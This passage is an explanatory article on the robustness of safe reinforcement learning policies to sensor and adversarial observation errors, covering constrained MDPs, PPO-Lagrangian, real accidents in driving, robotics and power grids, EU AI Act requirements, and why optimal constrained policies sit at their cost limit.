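# Robustness of safe reinforcement learning policies to observation perturbations in autonomous driving, robotics and power grid control

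## Constrained policies and perturbed observations

In safe reinforcement learning, a controller learns a task by trial and error while keeping a separately measured safety cost under a limit. Researchers apply it to cars, robots and power grids, where the cost might count collisions, time spent over a speed threshold, or voltages outside their permitted band. Developers usually check the limit in a simulator that gives the controller exact readings. Real readings come from sensors and estimation software, and always contain some error. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022), Liu, Guo and colleagues found that simulated robots with safety costs close to zero heavily violated their constraints when small errors, chosen to cause harm, were added to their readings. The meaning of this result depends on how the safety limit and the allowed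 errors are defined.

### Reinforcement learning with a cost limit

In reinforcement learning, a controller acts on an environment in discrete time steps. The state $s_t$ describes the environment at step $t$, for instance the position and speed of a car. The controller takes an action $a_t$, such as a steering angle. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$, which depends only on the current state and action, and returns a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. This model is called a Markov decision process. The policy $\pi$ is the learned rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. In current work it is nearly always a neural network, and it often outputs a probability $\pi(a|s)$ for each action. The controller then samples an action from this distribution.

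Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The expectation averages over the randomness in the starting state, the environment and the policy's choice of actions. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now.

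A designer can include safety in the reward by subtracting a penalty for each collision, but must then choose the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the car accepts a collision whenever the time saved outweighs the penalty, and if it is too large, the car may learn to stay parked. Liu and colleagues add that a single combined number is hard to interpret, whereas separate totals for reward and cost let an engineer monitor each.

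The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which goes back to work by Eitan Altman in the 1990s, keeps the two apart. It adds a cost $c_t$ at every step and a cost limit $d$, and asks for

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d.$$

In the simplest case the cost is 1 for each step in violation and 0 otherwise. For example, in Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, a run lasts up to 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, as Tetteh and Fleming describe in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026). In the tasks with a speed threshold, a policy therefore meets the constraint if it exceeds the threshold for no more than 25 steps per run on average. The software trains on discounted totals but the evaluation adds up undiscounted costs, so a violation late in a run weighs much less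 in training than in evaluation.

A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy that earns the most reward. Any policy that would earn more than the solution breaks the limit, and Liu and colleagues call such policies tempting. For CMDPs with finitely many states and actions, Altman's theory also shows that the solution needs no memory of the past, though it may have to randomize between actions to meet the limit exactly. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) sets out these results in full.

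### How PPO-Lagrangian finds such a policy

Most algorithms for this problem turn the limit into a price. They introduce a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and work with the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d).$$

With $\lambda$ held fixed, maximizing this expression is ordinary reinforcement learning on the adjusted reward $r - \lambda c$. The difficulty is finding the $\lambda$ at which the cost equals the limit, and PPO-Lagrangian learns it along with the policy. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard training algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. One round of PPO-Lagrangian runs as follows.

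1. The current policy controls the simulated system for a batch of episodes, meaning complete runs, while the software records reward and cost at each step.
2. Two further neural networks estimate how much reward and how much cost the policy can expect from each state onward. Comparing these estimates with what happened gives two advantages for every action: $A^r$, how much more reward the action brought than the policy's average in that state, and $A^c$, the same for cost.
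3. The algorithm merges them into $A^r - \lambda A^c$.
4. The PPO update makes actions with a positive merged advantage more likely and the rest less likely. It gives no credit for moving a probability beyond a narrow band around its old value, which keeps one batch from changing the policy drastically.
5. The multiplier moves by $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\hat J_c - d))$, where $\hat J_c$ is the mean cost of the batch and $\alpha$ a small step size.

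*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the update in the last step. Suppose the limit is 25, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\lambda$ is 1. A batch with mean cost 45 raises $\lambda$ to 1.2, so the next policy update weighs violations more heavily. If the mean cost then drops to 15, $\lambda$ falls to 1.1 and violations weigh slightly less against reward. The floor at zero prevents the algorithm from rewarding violations.

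This rule is known to make the cost oscillate around its limit. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast, and it peaks as the cost reaches the limit. The cost then drops below the limit, the multiplier decays, and the cycle repeats. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) identified the rule as integral control and damped the oscillations by making the multiplier also respond to the violation's current size and rate of change. Liu and colleagues used this version in their experiments.

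Neither version guarantees that the finished policy meets its limit. Altman's theory shows that the right Lagrange multiplier recovers the constrained optimum in finite problems, but that result does not carry over to neural networks trained on samples. Results vary by task. The PPO-Lagrangian policies of Liu and colleagues had average costs between 0 and about 4.6 per run on six simulated locomotion tasks with accurate readings. Tetteh and Fleming trained PPO-Lagrangian four times on a navigation task among hazards and measured a mean cost of 55, against a limit of 25. A policy that exceeds its limit even with accurate readings is already unsafe, so a robustness test is informative mainly for policies that start within their limits.

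### What an observation perturbation is

Up to here the policy has acted on the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, changed exactly one thing. They put a function $\nu$ between the environment and the policy, so that in state $s$ the policy receives $\nu(s)$ and draws its action from $\pi(a|\nu(s))$. Liu and colleagues carried this over to the CMDP. The long-run cost of the perturbed policy, written $\pi\circ\nu$, satisfies

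$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[c_t + \gamma V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}(s_{t+1})\right],$$

where the policy draws the action $a_t$ from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s_t))$ and the environment then draws the next state from $p(\cdot|s_t,a_t)$. The function $\nu$ enters only as the input to the policy. The next state still follows from the true $s$, and so does the cost. Take a robot half a metre from a boundary whose reading puts it at 0.8 metres. The robot picks an action suited to 0.8 metres and then carries it out from half a metre away. That is why the harm is not simply the cost of being in the wrong place: it comes from a mismatch between an action and the place where it happens.

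Without a restriction on $\nu$ the question would be trivial, since no controller can cope with readings that bear no relation to the truth. Most studies therefore set a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ and require

$$\|\nu(s) - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

which means that no single observed quantity may be off by more than $\epsilon$. Suppose a robot observes its distance to a wall, truly 2.00 metres, and its speed, truly 1.00 metres per second, and the budget is 0.05 in these units. The distance reading may then lie anywhere from 1.95 to 2.05 and the speed reading anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05, and both may sit at an extreme at once. A reading of 2.05 and 0.95 makes the robot appear farther from the wall and slower than it is, and both errors favour braking late. A budget on the combined (Euclidean) length of the error would be tighter here: if the two errors were equal, each could reach only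 about 0.035.

Because the bound applies to each coordinate separately, the same $\epsilon$ allows more total error in a system with more sensors. If 100 observed quantities are all perturbed by the full $\epsilon$, the error vector is ten times as long as it would be with one. Two budgets are also comparable only when the observations are scaled the same way, since 0.05 means something different for a distance in metres than for a reading rescaled to its usual spread. Liu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 0.05 for their simulated cars and 0.025 for drones and four-legged robots.

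### Other things that can go wrong

Robustness can also refer to handling changes in the dynamics or noise on the action. When ice on a road changes the dynamics, the car's readings are still correct, but the same steering angle moves the car differently. Researchers model this with robust Markov decision processes, in which the transition probabilities vary, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that model for changes in physical quantities such as mass or length. Action noise occurs between the policy and the motor, as when the policy commands two degrees of steering and the wheels turn three. Observation errors also cause harm through the action, but they can only produce actions that the policy would choose for some reading within the perturbation budget. A policy whose output barely changes between nearby readings therefore limits the effect of observation errors, but not of action noise.

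An observation perturbation, as the term is used here, changes the input to a trained policy network but not the network itself. Corrupted rewards and tampered training data instead distort what the policy learns. Adversarial training, a remedy for observation perturbations, deliberately includes perturbed observations in training. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for comparing robust methods, treats disruptions of the observed state, the observed reward, the action and the dynamics as separate settings.

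The most closely related problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the policy receives incomplete information under a fixed probability rule, as with a camera that cannot see behind a truck. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) points out that the perturbed problem is a POMDP if $\nu$ is fixed in advance. The worst $\nu$, however, depends on the policy, so retraining the policy to resist one $\nu$ changes which $\nu$ is worst. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is optimal with true readings earns no reward once the worst perturbation mixes the states up, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and still earns some. They also prove that under the worst perturbation there may be no policy that is best from every state, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many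 states and actions always has one.

### Natural errors, adversarial errors and the worst case

Natural perturbations, such as sensor noise, a missing measurement or a constant bias, arise on their own. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a car whose satellite positioning is slightly off drives into a wall because it plans its route from the wrong place. Adversarial perturbations are those that do the most harm within the budget, and finding them requires a search that uses the policy itself. They are worth studying even without an attacker, because "adversary" in this literature often just means the worst case over all permitted errors. If the expected cost stays under the limit in that case, it does so for every error in the budget, including natural ones.

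Random testing gives no such assurance because it can miss rare combinations of errors. If ten sensors err independently and uniformly across their permitted ranges, and serious trouble requires each to be in the worst tenth of its range, that combination occurs on average once in ten billion steps. This rarity is also the best argument against designing for the worst case, since guarding against such an unlikely event may reduce performance for no benefit. However, that argument is weaker when errors are not independent. A localization error shifts every quantity computed from the vehicle's position at the same moment, so natural errors can line up much more often than the calculation implies.

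The assurance holds only within the budget, and a dead sensor or a dropped data packet can exceed any small $\epsilon$. It also requires the true maximum, while experiments use an approximate search that may miss it. Such a search can show that a policy is vulnerable, but not that it withstands every error within the budget. Zhang and colleagues also assume that $\nu$ depends only on the current state and never changes, which excludes a sensor that drifts over time.

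### Safe on average and safe in each run

The CMDP limits only the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it while some runs far exceed the limit. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that finishes 90 of 100 runs at cost 0 and the other 10 at cost 100. Its mean cost is 10, well under a limit of 25, but one run in ten has a cost of four times the limit. The multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian cannot correct this because its update depends only on the mean cost.

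Because the mean can hide the worst runs, the study also averages the worst tenth, known as the conditional value at risk. For five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks with accurate observations, this average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. One algorithm, constrained policy optimization, kept its mean within the limit on one task, at 19 against 25, but its worst tenth still averaged 139 and it earned little reward. Stricter constraints aimed at the tail did not help on the navigation task with dense hazards, where the reward collapsed before the tail came under the limit. On locomotion tasks, several methods brought the tail under the limit and kept the reward from collapsing. The methods tried so far therefore achieve tail safety on some tasks but not on others.

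A stronger requirement is a bound on the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how an average constraint can enforce one. For a run of $T+1$ steps and a tolerated probability $\delta$, the cost is $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ in unsafe states and $-\delta/(T+1)$ in safe ones, and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, this limits the expected number of unsafe steps per run to $\delta$, and the probability of any unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number. With $\delta = 0.01$, the policy may average at most one unsafe step per hundred runs. An average limit of 25 unsafe steps per run does not bound the probability, since every run could contain 25. The average constraint can also reject a policy that meets the probability target. For example, a policy that becomes unsafe in one run out of 200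 and then stays unsafe for 100 steps meets the target of 0.01, but its expected count of 0.5 violates the constraint.

The strictest definition of safety allows no constraint violation at any step. Kushwaha and colleagues note that limits on a robot's torque, a car's distance to the vehicle ahead or the voltage in a grid are naturally of this type. Developers often enforce them with a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action before the system carries it out. Meeting the total budget in a CMDP does not guarantee this kind of safety, because the policy can still take an isolated dangerous action.

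These distinctions still apply when observations are perturbed. The robust version of the problem in Liu and colleagues requires $J_c(\pi\circ\nu) \le d$ for every $\nu$ within the budget. This constraint covers the worst case over observation errors, but $J_c$ is still an average over runs, so a policy can satisfy it while some of its runs exceed the limit, even with perfect readings.

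## Why wrong observations matter in cars, robots and power grids

Liu and colleagues perturbed the observations of policies controlling simulated robots, so the resulting constraint violations harmed nobody. Their finding matters for real cars, robots and power grids if breaking a constraint there can injure people or damage equipment, if observations are often wrong, and if a policy that meets its limit on correct observations may break it on wrong ones. Accident records and sensor specifications provide evidence about the first two premises, while the third depends on the policy.

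### What a broken constraint can do

In driving, a collision does harm directly. Speeding makes collisions more severe, even if it makes them no more likely, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. A car at 60 km/h enters a collision with 44% more kinetic energy than it would at 50 km/h.

A robot arm that works near people has to stay inside its workspace and limit the force of any contact. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, sets force limits by body region. The limit for a hand trapped against a surface is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The specification models the hand as a spring that pushes back with 75 newtons per millimetre of compression. A stiff arm that travels 2 millimetres too far after touching a trapped hand therefore presses with about 150 newtons, which exceeds the limit. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe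 Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also lists damage to the robot and the objects it handles as risks.

Grid operators have to keep voltages within a set range and the current on each line below its rating. In the United States, the normal range for customers is within 5% of the nominal voltage. High voltage damages equipment, and low voltage makes motors draw more current, which can pull the voltage down further. An overloaded line heats up and sags until it touches a tree or its protection disconnects it. Its power then moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn.

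Simulated grids often fail through this sequence. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, collected about 40,000 failed runs of three automatic controllers on a simulated 118-node network, including a baseline that never intervened. About 30% of the failures fell into a group with overloaded and disconnected lines. One step before those failures, almost four lines were out of service on average and the most heavily loaded line carried 143% of its capacity. The controllers had correct observations, so these runs show what follows from a violation, not how often bad data causes one.

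### Wrong readings on the road

An automated car combines cameras, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and often radar. Detection software finds objects in this data, and tracking software links the detections over time to estimate each object's path and speed. The car also estimates its own position. A driving policy usually receives the output of this chain, so an error at any stage reaches the policy.

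The size of the errors varies widely between stages. Lidar measures distance to within a few centimetres. According to the US government, satellite positioning in a smartphone is typically accurate to about 4.9 metres under open sky, which is more than the width of a lane. Cars that need better accuracy match their lidar scans to a stored map, a method for which Levinson and Thrun reported errors below 10 centimetres in 2010.

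A driving policy relies on estimates of where other road users are and how fast they are moving, and these estimates can be wrong. On nuScenes, a public benchmark of recorded city driving, the 2021 single-camera detector FCOS3D misplaced the objects it found by an average of 0.69 metres and misjudged their speed by about 1.4 metres per second. StreamPETR, a 2023 system that combines several cameras and successive frames, reduced these errors to about 0.48 metres and 0.24 metres per second. Over two seconds, the speed error alone would shift an object's predicted position by almost 3 metres with FCOS3D and about half a metre with StreamPETR. These averages leave out objects that the detectors missed altogether, and missing an object can be more dangerous than misplacing it.

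Such errors can lead to deaths. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 100 metres away, several times the distance it needed for a hard stop. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her tracking history each time the class changed, so it failed to predict that she was moving into the car's path. The investigators named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

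Machine learning contributed to the perception software in that car. The investigation gives no indication that a policy trained by reinforcement learning chose the car's actions, and it describes programmed rules, including a one-second delay before emergency braking. The crash is therefore evidence about faulty observation and its consequences, but not about safe RL.

### Wrong readings in robots

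A robot arm measures its own posture much more accurately than its surroundings. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, and a typical small industrial arm returns to a taught position within a few hundredths of a millimetre (its repeatability). Its absolute accuracy, meaning how close it gets to a position specified in coordinates, is often at least ten times worse.

Robots detect objects and people with cameras, and software uses the images to estimate their position and orientation, together called the pose. Intel specifies an error of up to 2% at 2 metres, or 4 centimetres, for its D435 depth camera, which is common in research robots. This is hundreds of times larger than the arm's repeatability and twenty times the 2 millimetres that are enough to exceed the hand-force limit in the example above. Arms that share space with people therefore also need force sensing, speed limits or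 soft covers. A mobile robot must also estimate its own pose, which is difficult because wheels slip and feet slide.

In November 2023 an industrial robot at a vegetable sorting plant in South Gyeongsang, South Korea, killed a robotics company worker who was checking its sensor. Police said the arm, which moved boxes of peppers, had apparently misidentified him as a box. It grabbed him and crushed him against a conveyor belt. According to news reports, sensor problems had delayed a test run. These findings were preliminary, and safety procedures may also have failed, since nobody should be within reach of a powered arm during an inspection. The reports mention no learned controller.

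### Wrong readings in power grids

A control centre receives voltages, power flows and the open or closed status of switches from meters across the network. These measurements contain errors and do not cover every point, so software called a state estimator computes the voltages that best fit the measurements and the network's physical laws. A grid policy may observe the meter readings, the estimate or both.

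Grid meters are fairly accurate. A voltage transformer of the common accuracy class 0.5 may be off by 0.5% near its rated voltage, and the standard for synchronized grid sensors (phasor measurement units) allows a total error of 1%. Even a 1% error matters when the voltage must stay within 5% of nominal. If the true voltage is 5.5% above nominal and the reading is 1% too low, the policy observes about 4.4%, which is within the limit. Most local distribution networks also have few real-time meters, so operators fill the gaps with typical demand profiles, which can be wrong by far more than 1%.

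Missing data, failed meters and wrong switch positions cause larger errors. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, describe missing or wrong data as common in real grids. In their simulations, a fifth of the randomly introduced faults set a reading to zero, and the rest multiplied it by a random factor. Faults lasted 30 minutes on average. These settings are plausible assumptions, not field measurements. Published statistics on how often control centres work with bad data are scarce.

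The blackout of 14 August 2003 began with this kind of error. Around noon a transmission line in Indiana went out of service, but the state estimator at MISO, the regional coordinator, still treated it as connected and gave no usable result. An engineer corrected the line's status but forgot to turn the estimator's automatic runs back on. When the estimator ran again, it had the wrong status for another line. MISO had no working estimate of its network's state for most of the afternoon. Meanwhile, a software fault silenced the alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose lines were failing after contact with trees.

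The August 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Anderson and Bell estimated in 2012 that it caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City. Human operators ran the grid with conventional software, not a learned controller. Bad data was one of several causes. The joint US–Canadian investigation also faulted the utility FirstEnergy for inadequate tree trimming and poor understanding of its own system.

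The Tempe, South Gyeongsang and 2003 events support only the first two premises. The third follows in part from the definitions, since the usual limit constrains $J_c(\pi)$ but not $J_c(\pi\circ\nu)$. Liu and colleagues confirmed it in simulation, and Fan and colleagues cite other policies that broke their constraints under small errors, sometimes with no loss of reward.

### How far reinforcement learning is deployed

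Of the three domains, robotics has gone furthest in using reinforcement learning in products. Since 2024, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot has used a learned policy to set parameters for a conventional walking controller. Makers of other four-legged and humanoid robots use learned policies to command the joints directly. Most of these policies control balance and walking, while conventional software or a human operator decides where the robot goes.

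It is less clear what role reinforcement learning plays in the software of cars on the road. Waymo carries paying passengers without a human driver in several US cities, but neither it nor its competitors publish enough about training to settle the question. Waymo researchers reported in 2022 that reinforcement learning in simulation made a policy trained on human driving safer in difficult situations. This shows industrial interest in the method, but it doesn't establish that Waymo's taxis use such a policy.

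In power grids, reinforcement learning is mostly limited to simulation or to advising human operators. Lehna and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers test most learned controllers for grid switching on Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. One early exception was a voltage-control prototype at the Jiangsu grid company in China, which its developers connected to the control centre's software in 2019. In a setup that Tjhay and colleagues studied in 2025, a human dispatcher monitors the network at five-minute intervals. The policy recommends an action, such as rerouting power through a substation, with the action's predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher then accepts the recommendation, asks for an explanation or looks for another solution.

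Public descriptions of the commercial systems generally don't mention a separate cost limit, so safe RL is probably rarer in use than reinforcement learning as a whole.

### Objections to the case

Few safe RL policies are deployed, which is a good reason to doubt that perturbed observations cause much harm through them today. None of the events described above involved one. This is a weaker reason to delay testing, because training largely fixes how a policy responds to wrong readings. Its developer therefore has to find the fault before installation, and a first failure in a power grid or a fleet of cars can be very harmful.

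Having the policy only advise a human dispatcher protects the grid less than it appears to. Suppose a meter shows a line at 80% of its rating when the line is at 105%. The policy may recommend an action that adds load to the line, and if it predicts the effect from the same reading, the dispatcher will see a harmless result. A manual simulation that starts from the same data will not reveal the error either. The dispatcher can only catch it with independent information, such as another meter or a call to the substation.

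Grid operators already screen their data. A state estimator compares each measurement with the value implied by its estimate of the grid's state. The usual test flags a measurement if the difference exceeds about three times its expected standard deviation. Suppose meters at the two ends of a short line should agree, but one shows 100 megawatts and the other shows 150. If nearby meters support the first reading, the software can remove the second as faulty. This check rarely misses large isolated errors where meters are plentiful, so an experiment that feeds such errors straight to a policy exaggerates the danger.

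The check has known gaps, though. With a typical meter error of 1%, a single reading that is off by 2% will usually pass, because the threshold has to tolerate ordinary noise. Errors that agree with each other can pass at any size, since the test only measures disagreement. Parts of the network with few meters also offer little to compare a reading with. Tjhay and colleagues set their perturbation budget at 10% because Zheng and colleagues had claimed that state estimation does not detect changes up to that size. The true threshold depends on the number and placement of the meters, so 10% may be too large for a well-measured grid. Another gap is that when the estimator produces a visibly poor solution, operators may have no correct one to replace it, as happened in the 2003 case.

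Cars and robots can compare sensors in a similar way, for example by checking a camera's distance estimate against lidar. This helps when one sensor fails, but it would not have solved the problem in Tempe, where the sensors detected the pedestrian and the error was in interpreting the detections.

Conventional controllers also act on wrong readings, as the three events show, so observation error is not a weakness of learned policies alone. However, an engineer can work out its effect more easily in a simple controller than in a neural network. A simple steering controller might turn the wheel by 0.5 degrees for each metre of distance from the lane centre. A position error of 0.2 metres then changes its command by 0.1 degrees wherever the car is. In a neural network the corresponding ratio changes from one observation to the next, and an engineer has to search for the places where it is large.

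A direct comparison also favours conventional control. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), Chen, Arnold and colleagues changed the demand and renewable generation figures given to a learned voltage controller by at most 5%. In one test case, the grid then left its safe operating range by more than three times as much as under model-based control. This evidence is limited because the search for harmful errors targeted the learned controller, which may have made model-based control look better by comparison. The learned controller was also an ordinary RL policy, trained without the physical limits as explicit constraints. Complex conventional software can be brittle too, as the rules in Uber's car were. Learned policies are therefore not the only controllers that need robustness tests, but they still need them.

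### Legal requirements and the formal standard

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its main technical duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur within them or in their environment (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make the model err, so it covers both natural and adversarial perturbations. It sets no perturbation budget or tolerated rate of violations, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

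These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late. Systems used in areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include electricity supply, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems classified as high-risk because product safety law covers them have until 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before its deadline generally falls under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

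Article 15 reaches the three domains unequally:

- **Power grids.** The article applies directly, but only to a safety component, which the Omnibus defines as a component that serves to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. On its *Critical Infrastructure* page, which refers to draft guidelines, the European Commission counts a tool that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown. Demand forecasts fall outside, and so do warnings that merely add to an operator's options. The examples do not include a policy that recommends switching actions, so its status is uncertain, although Tjhay and colleagues treat this task as high-risk.
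- **Robots.** The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes industrial robots, out of the group of products to which the article applies directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- **Cars.** EU vehicle approval law already stood outside that group. The robustness requirements therefore reach an automated car only through future vehicle rules, and Annex III's entry on road traffic concerns infrastructure such as traffic lights.

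The Act does not prescribe a method for demonstrating robustness. One candidate is ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, published in August 2023. It covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set instead of testing samples. The user models the system, states the requirement mathematically, and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. According to the standard's introduction, such methods can be difficult to scale.

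It names four properties: stability (how far the output stays the same when the input changes), sensitivity (how far the output varies), relevance (which inputs affect the output most) and reachability (whether an agent can reach a given set of states in its environment). For a driving policy, a stability proof might establish that no reading within $\epsilon$ of the true one changes the steering angle by more than one degree. This does not bound the cost of a whole run, because one degree may be harmless on an empty road but fatal beside a truck. Reachability is more closely related to safety. A proof that the car cannot reach any collision state would be stronger than any limit on average cost, but it requires a reliable model of the other traffic.

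Tjhay and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 24029-2 mainly addresses tasks such as classification and regression and lacks performance metrics for its properties. For grid policies, they measure stability by counting how often perturbed readings change the recommended action, and reachability by counting the steps before the simulated grid fails. Both counts come from sampled runs, so they can reveal a weakness but cannot provide the proof that the standard aims for.

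## Why the best safe policy sits at the edge of its constraint

A policy whose expected cost is well below the limit can absorb some extra violations when its observations are wrong, but maximizing reward tends to use up that margin. Liu et al. (ICLR 2023) proved that if breaking the limit would earn more reward, the best policy within the limit has an expected cost exactly equal to it. Any observation error that raises this cost, even slightly, then violates the constraint.

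### Tempting policies

A policy is tempting if it earns more reward than $\pi^*$, the best policy that meets the limit. Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow truck on a two-lane road. Each step in the oncoming lane has a cost of 1, and the limit is an average cost of 5 per run. A policy that always stays behind the truck earns a reward of 100 at no cost, while one that always overtakes earns 160 at a cost of 20. The policy that always overtakes is tempting if no policy within the limit earns as much as 160.

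Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than $\pi^*$, the feasible policy with the most reward, and they call a problem tempting if it has at least one such policy. They prove that every tempting policy violates the constraint, since a tempting policy that met the limit would be a feasible policy with more reward than $\pi^*$, which contradicts the definition of $\pi^*$.

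The proof uses little more than the definitions, but it also has a consequence for observation errors. The perturbed policy $\pi^*\circ\nu$ still assigns an action to every true state, so it is itself a policy of the original problem. If the errors raise its reward above that of $\pi^*$, it is a tempting policy and must violate the constraint. This holds only for the optimal policy, and only for errors that raise its reward.

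### Why the optimal policy uses its whole limit

Suppose someone claims that staying behind the truck is the optimal policy. It leaves the entire limit of 5 unused. A better policy flips a weighted coin at the start of each run and overtakes with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{d - J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi^*)} = \frac{5 - 0}{20 - 0} = 0.25,$$

where $\pi'$ is the overtaking policy. Its expected cost is $0.25 \times 20 = 5$, which meets the limit. Its expected reward is $0.75 \times 100 + 0.25 \times 160 = 115$, which beats 100, so staying behind was not optimal after all. The same construction improves on any policy whose cost is below the limit, as long as a tempting policy exists to mix in. In a tempting problem the optimal policy therefore satisfies $J_c(\pi^*) = d$.

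The equality holds only on average: a quarter of the runs in this example have a cost of 20.

An ordinary policy responds only to the current state, so it cannot remember a coin flip. Liu and colleagues therefore prove the result for a larger class of policies, which carry an indicator fixed at the start of the run. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed that the indicator is unnecessary in problems with finitely many states and actions. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, the share of discounted time it spends in each state taking each action. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these shares. Averaging the occupancy measures of two policies gives the occupancy measure of a third, which has no memory and randomizes its action in each state. This third policy has the same expected reward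 and cost as flipping a coin between the two. Behind the truck, it would pull out with a small probability at each step.

### A speed limit and a sensor that reads low

In Liu and colleagues' Run task, a simulated robot earns reward for moving towards a distant target. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit and another 1 for each step outside two side boundaries. Moving faster earns more reward, which makes some policies that break the speed limit tempting.

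In a simplified version, the speed limit is 1.5, each run lasts 300 steps, and the policy may speed on an average of at most 5 steps per run. A policy that holds its measured speed at 1.49 never speeds if the sensor is accurate. If the sensor reads 0.05 too low, the robot's true speed is 1.54, and it speeds on all 300 steps, sixty times the permitted average. A policy that aims for 1.40 reaches 1.45 with the same faulty sensor and never speeds, but it covers about 6% less distance.

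Errors in the other direction do not make up for this. A sensor that reads 0.05 too high slows the first robot to 1.44, but the robot's cost was already zero and cannot fall further. Suppose the sensor has a constant bias in each run, drawn uniformly from −0.05 to 0.05. The policy that aims for 1.49 then exceeds the speed limit in 40% of runs and averages 120 violations per run, even though the sensor's average error is zero.

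The example also shows that a policy can be at an edge in two senses, with its total cost at the limit or its state close to the threshold for incurring cost. The theorem concerns total cost, and by that measure the policy at 1.49 has used none of its limit. An optimal policy would hold 1.5 and exceed it for an average of five steps per run. The sensor error does so much damage because the speed is only 0.01 below the threshold, and the five unused steps make little difference. Policies are often at both edges, since a reward for speed pushes them towards both, but a policy can be at one without the other. A robot that cuts the corner of a hazard zone for five steps and spends the rest of the run far from any hazard also uses its whole limit, yet a small position error might add only a step or two to its cost, which would break the constraint slightly.

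Training against a tighter limit may not restore the reserve. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses a tighter limit so that errors made during learning do not push the finished policy over the real one. The method requires a policy that meets the tighter limit. In the speed example, tightening the limit from 5 to 0 removes only the few steps of deliberate speeding. The robot would still travel at 1.5, and the same low reading would still make it speed for the whole run. Lowering the speed threshold used in training would protect it but reduce its reward.

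### How much cost an observation error can add

Liu and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the damage. These depend on how sharply the policy reacts to its readings, which they measure with a constant $L$:

$$D_{TV}\big[\pi(\cdot|s'),\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big] \le L\,\|s'-s\|.$$

The left side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of actions. With $L = 1$ and a perturbation budget of $\epsilon = 0.05$, a wrong reading can change the probability of any set of actions by at most 5 percentage points. A policy that ignores its readings has $L = 0$.

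Their one-step bound covers an error in a single state $s$, after which the readings are correct again. The added cost is at most

$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

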